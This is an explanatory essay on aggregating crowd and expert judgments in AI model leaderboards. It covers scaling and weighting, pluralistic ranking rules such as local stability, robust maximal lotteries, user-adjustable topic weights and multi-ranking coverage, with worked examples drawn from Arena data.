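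The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes a common solution called min-max. It subtracts the lowest score from each score, divides by the range and multiplies by 100, so every scale runs from 0 to 100. If the crowd's ratings run from 900 to 1300 and the experts' marks from 2 to 4.5, the crowd gap becomes 20, the expert gap becomes 80, and the switching weight becomes 20%.

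Min-max scaling depends on the best and worst models on the list, so adding a model can change the order of the others. Suppose the experts have 15% of the weight, so the polished model leads. A weak new model then joins with a crowd rating of 500 and an expert mark of 2. The crowd's range doubles, the gap between the first two models' scaled crowd scores shrinks to 10, and the expert weight at which the lead switches falls to 11%. The cautious model now leads, although nobody has changed their mind about either model. An organizer can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, or by having both groups make pairwise comparisons and converting them to ratings with the same formula.

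Giving each group a weight of 50% doesn't give them equal influence. Random error compresses the crowd's ratings, so the larger gaps between the experts' ratings tend to decide the combined ranking. Stretching the crowd's ratings to match would help if carelessness had compressed them, but it would exaggerate the crowd's preferences if people had no strong opinion.

### Choosing and publishing the weight

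Statistics can show how precise each group's score is, but not how much each group's preferences should count. A safety ranking should give no weight to votes for the three-hour bean recipe. If trained readers and commuters enjoy different stories, any weight between 0 and 1 favors someone. The European Commission recommends choosing weights that fit the goals of the index, which leaves the organizer to define them.

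Saisana and Tarantola (2002), writing about composite indicators for governments, warn that weights can be challenged politically. They recommend making the choice of weights transparent and using a composite alongside its underlying indicators. For an AI leaderboard, that would mean publishing *w* and both groups' scores. The organizer should also choose *w* before seeing the results, because an organizer who knows that the switching weight is 4.5% can pick the winner.

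*Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), on evaluating AI-generated user interfaces, is an example of openly stated weights, though its judges are personas simulated by AI. Each judge's weight is proportional to

1 + 0.5 × expertise + 0.5 × representativeness

Both qualities range from 0 to 1, so no judge can count more than twice as much as another. A perfect expert who is nothing like the intended user gets a weight of 1.5, and so does a typical user with no expertise. The formula counts the two qualities equally, and because this choice is easy to see, it is also easy to dispute.

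### Pluralistic leaderboards

A weighted average still produces a single list, and one group's favorites can fill the top of it. Suppose 70 lay voters and 30 experts rank six AI models:

| Voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 70 lay voters | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 30 experts | F, E, D, C, B, A |

In every pairing, 70 of the 100 voters prefer the model that comes earlier in the alphabet, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from A to F. The top three are the ones the experts like least, so an expert who tries only those three will not see any model they would have chosen.

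*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example with a 60 to 40 split and compares it with a second electorate of ten small groups whose tastes overlap. Each pairing splits 60 to 40 in the same direction in both electorates, so Bradley-Terry produces the same ranking. But in the second electorate, everyone's favorite is in the top three. The vote totals for each pair therefore can't show whether a list suits everyone or shuts out 40% of the voters.

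Their remedy is local stability, a rule from research on electing committees. A list of *k* models is locally stable unless more than 1/*k* of the voters prefer the same missing model to every model on the list. In a ranking, the top *k* models must be locally stable for every *k*.

In the example with 30 experts, the rule does not change the top three. The experts all prefer F to A, B and C, but they make up 30% of the voters, which is below the one-third threshold for choosing three models. The threshold for choosing four is a quarter, so A, B, C and D would break the rule, and the top four has to include F. With 34 experts, F would also have to be in the top three.

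Local stability is weak protection in other ways too. Giving the experts one place satisfies it, however long the list is. It also doesn't restrict which model comes first, so a ranking that starts with F, A, B, C would pass even though 70 of the 100 voters like F least. And if experts cast 200 of 10,200 votes, as in the earlier pooling example, local stability guarantees them nothing until the list has 52 models.

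A stricter rule, proportionality for solid coalitions, would give the 30 experts a place in the top three, because the threshold for one of three places is a quarter of the voters. It would give them three places in a top ten if they agreed on the three best models. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no method can reliably check this rule for a list of *k* models if each voter compares only *k* models. A small expert panel could avoid this problem by ranking all the models.

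#### The algorithm and its guarantee

To build a stable list, the algorithm samples voters and picks a batch of models that suits many of them. It then sets aside the satisfied voters, samples from the rest, and picks a smaller batch for them, repeating these steps until the list is full. A voter counts as satisfied if their favorite in the chosen batch is at least as good as their favorite in roughly a quarter of the alternative batches. To produce a ranking, the algorithm builds lists of one, two, four, eight models and so on, and adds the new models from each list below the earlier ones.

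The algorithm works without identifying which voters are experts, but its proven guarantee is much weaker than the rule itself. The limit is about 16/*k* of the voters for a single list, instead of 1/*k*, and about 64/*k* for a ranking. A limit above 100% protects no one, so the guarantee has no effect for rankings of up to 64 models. It would not protect the 30 experts in any list shorter than 214.

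The algorithm did better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 AI models and the 20 largest prompt categories from Arena, and gave each simulated voter a random variation on one category's ranking. When the variations were small, Bradley-Terry's top four and top five broke the rule. The new algorithm's rankings satisfied it at every length, as did those of a simpler version that adds one model at a time.

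The published rankings suggest what went wrong. Two categories, with 30% of the simulated voters, ranked a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro first, while Bradley-Terry ranked it sixth. This resembles the example with 30 experts, except that Bradley-Terry ranked the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro first. These voters would have lost little by using the finished version, but local stability counts even a slight preference in full.

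The methods would also be hard to run on a public platform. In one simulation, the main algorithm sampled 39,080 voters and required at least 24 comparisons from half of them, many more than a typical Chatbot Arena user makes. The algorithm also has to choose which pairs each person sees, so it can't use votes a platform has already collected.

### Lotteries over models

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with a probability for each model. A model's margin over a rival is the share of votes it wins minus the share it loses, so an 80% win rate is a margin of 0.6. In a maximal lottery, the probabilities are set so that no rival has a positive average margin over a model drawn with those probabilities.

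If one model beats every other, it gets 100% of the probability. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin, each gets a third. A company can't take probability from its competitors by releasing many near-copies of its model.

A maximal lottery can change abruptly when the mix of voters changes. In an example from the paper, English speakers prefer X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z, each by a margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer Z to X. If 51% of voters are English speakers, X beats both rivals and gets 100% of the probability. If 49% are English speakers, Z narrowly beats X, and the lottery gives X and Z 49.5% each and Y 1%.

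Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust version. The organizer decides how far the groups' shares of the vote may shift, and a program finds the probabilities that do best in the worst allowed case. With 70 lay voters and 30 experts, the ordinary lottery gives A 100%, and so does the robust one unless the experts' share may rise above half. If any mix is allowed, A and F get 50% each, and the lay voters' majority no longer matters. Choosing the allowed shift replaces choosing *w* and is just as much a value judgment.

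The researchers tested both versions on 37,109 Arena votes on 23 AI models, with prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, allowing larger shifts improved the results for the worst-served language and slightly worsened them for the best-served ones. It also reduced the gap between results on the original votes and on the held-back votes from about six percentage points to two.

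Some of the differences between languages rest on very few votes. English speakers preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other three groups preferred Gemini. This was among the sharpest disagreements in the data, but the pair received only 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. Five voters choosing at random between the two models would still produce a majority for one of them.

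It is also unclear how to use a result such as "50% A, 50% F". A company could route its users at random in those proportions, but letting them choose between A and F seems better. Neither option is acceptable if the experts dislike A because its canning advice is dangerous. Robust lotteries and local stability both treat each group's preferences as legitimate, so they suit differences in taste but not factual mistakes.

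### Leaderboards that users adjust

Another option is to let each user set the weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a tool that sorts Arena's prompts into topics. Users pick the topics they care about, can double the weight of some, and see how the ranking changes.

The main argument for the tool is that Arena's overall ranking depends on what its visitors ask about. In 135,634 votes from 2025, about 30% of prompts concerned software or AI. The overall ranking's correlation with the home maintenance ranking was above 0.93, but its correlation with the data processing ranking was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.

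Ten people with professional or academic experience of AI tried the tool for choosing a model. One saw that Kimi had won 100% of its battles in a category of mathematics education, but ignored the result because there had been so few battles. Another added related topics to get enough votes. The study shows that careful users can notice when there are too few votes, but it didn't test whether they chose better models than they would have with the ordinary leaderboard.

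Jung and colleagues warn that users may set weights that reflect narrow goals, incomplete understanding or their organization's biases. A manager who already likes one model can also adjust the weights until that model ranks first.

Choosing topics doesn't make the votes more expert, either. The researchers had two AI models check the answers to 2,143 mathematical questions, and in 23% of cases exactly one of the two answers was right. In those cases, voters chose the right answer only 74% of the time. These mistakes still affect the ranking for a user who gives mathematics all the weight. The same tool could include a slider for the experts' weight, but only if the platform had separate expert scores.

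### Five rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues looked for a small set of rankings that would represent nearly all of Arena's voters. They fitted 389 Bradley-Terry rankings, one to all the votes and the rest to groups defined by language, task or both. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner a high enough chance of winning, apparently 65% in the main result. Five rankings together covered more than 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%.

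That is weaker evidence for five groups of voters with different tastes than it sounds, because a set of rankings gets credit for a vote if any one of them predicts it. Five random orders of the models, with wide gaps between the ratings, would each have an even chance of putting a given vote's winner above its loser. At least one would therefore be right 1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97% of the time, even if the voters had all flipped coins.

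Moondra and colleagues did not select the rankings at random, but many come from small groups, whose rankings tend to have wide gaps. With the 65% threshold, one set of five consists of rankings for Thai prompts, creative prompts in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialized knowledge in Romanian. These five rankings have to account for tens of thousands of English votes. The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings.

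A better test would be to assign each voter to one of the five rankings in advance and see how well that ranking predicts their next votes. Without such a test, someone choosing an AI model can't know which of the five to use.

### One number or several

A single score is easier to use than separate rankings. A company that can afford only one chatbot has to choose one even when the rankings disagree, and a developer can't train a model toward five rankings at once without deciding how much each counts. If a leaderboard publishes only separate rankings, readers will combine them anyway, using unstated weights, and AI companies will advertise whichever ranking they lead.

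Separate scores show differences between the groups that are lost in a single number. The general ranking shows almost no preference between Opus and Grok, while the expert ranking shows a strong one. If the experts' weight is 4.5%, the two models tie at a combined score of 1464, and a reader would conclude that it doesn't matter which one they use. Two models could also tie because both groups find them equally good, which would call for a different decision.

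Separate rankings leave less data for each one. With 10,000 votes between two equally good models, the margin of error is about 7 rating points either way. With 400 expert votes it is about 34 points, so many differences in an expert ranking would be too small to distinguish from chance. Correcting crowd votes with the expert sample can narrow that margin somewhat.

It often makes sense to publish both groups' scores with their margins of error, and a combined score with the weight used. The weight affects the order of two models only when the groups rank them differently, and readers can then use the switching weight to see how much they would have to trust the experts for the result to change.

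Rankings for particular groups already exist. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government platform that collects votes on French-language conversations and has published a leaderboard since November 2025. Its developers call the rankings indicative rather than definitive, partly because the users are self-selected.

Khalaf and colleagues grouped voters by language, ethnicity, politics or the purpose of their prompt, while the other Arena studies used language and topic. None of these studies verified voters' expertise. Robust lotteries would work just as well with "licensed physicians" and "everyone else" as the two groups, but the platform would first have to verify who the physicians are.
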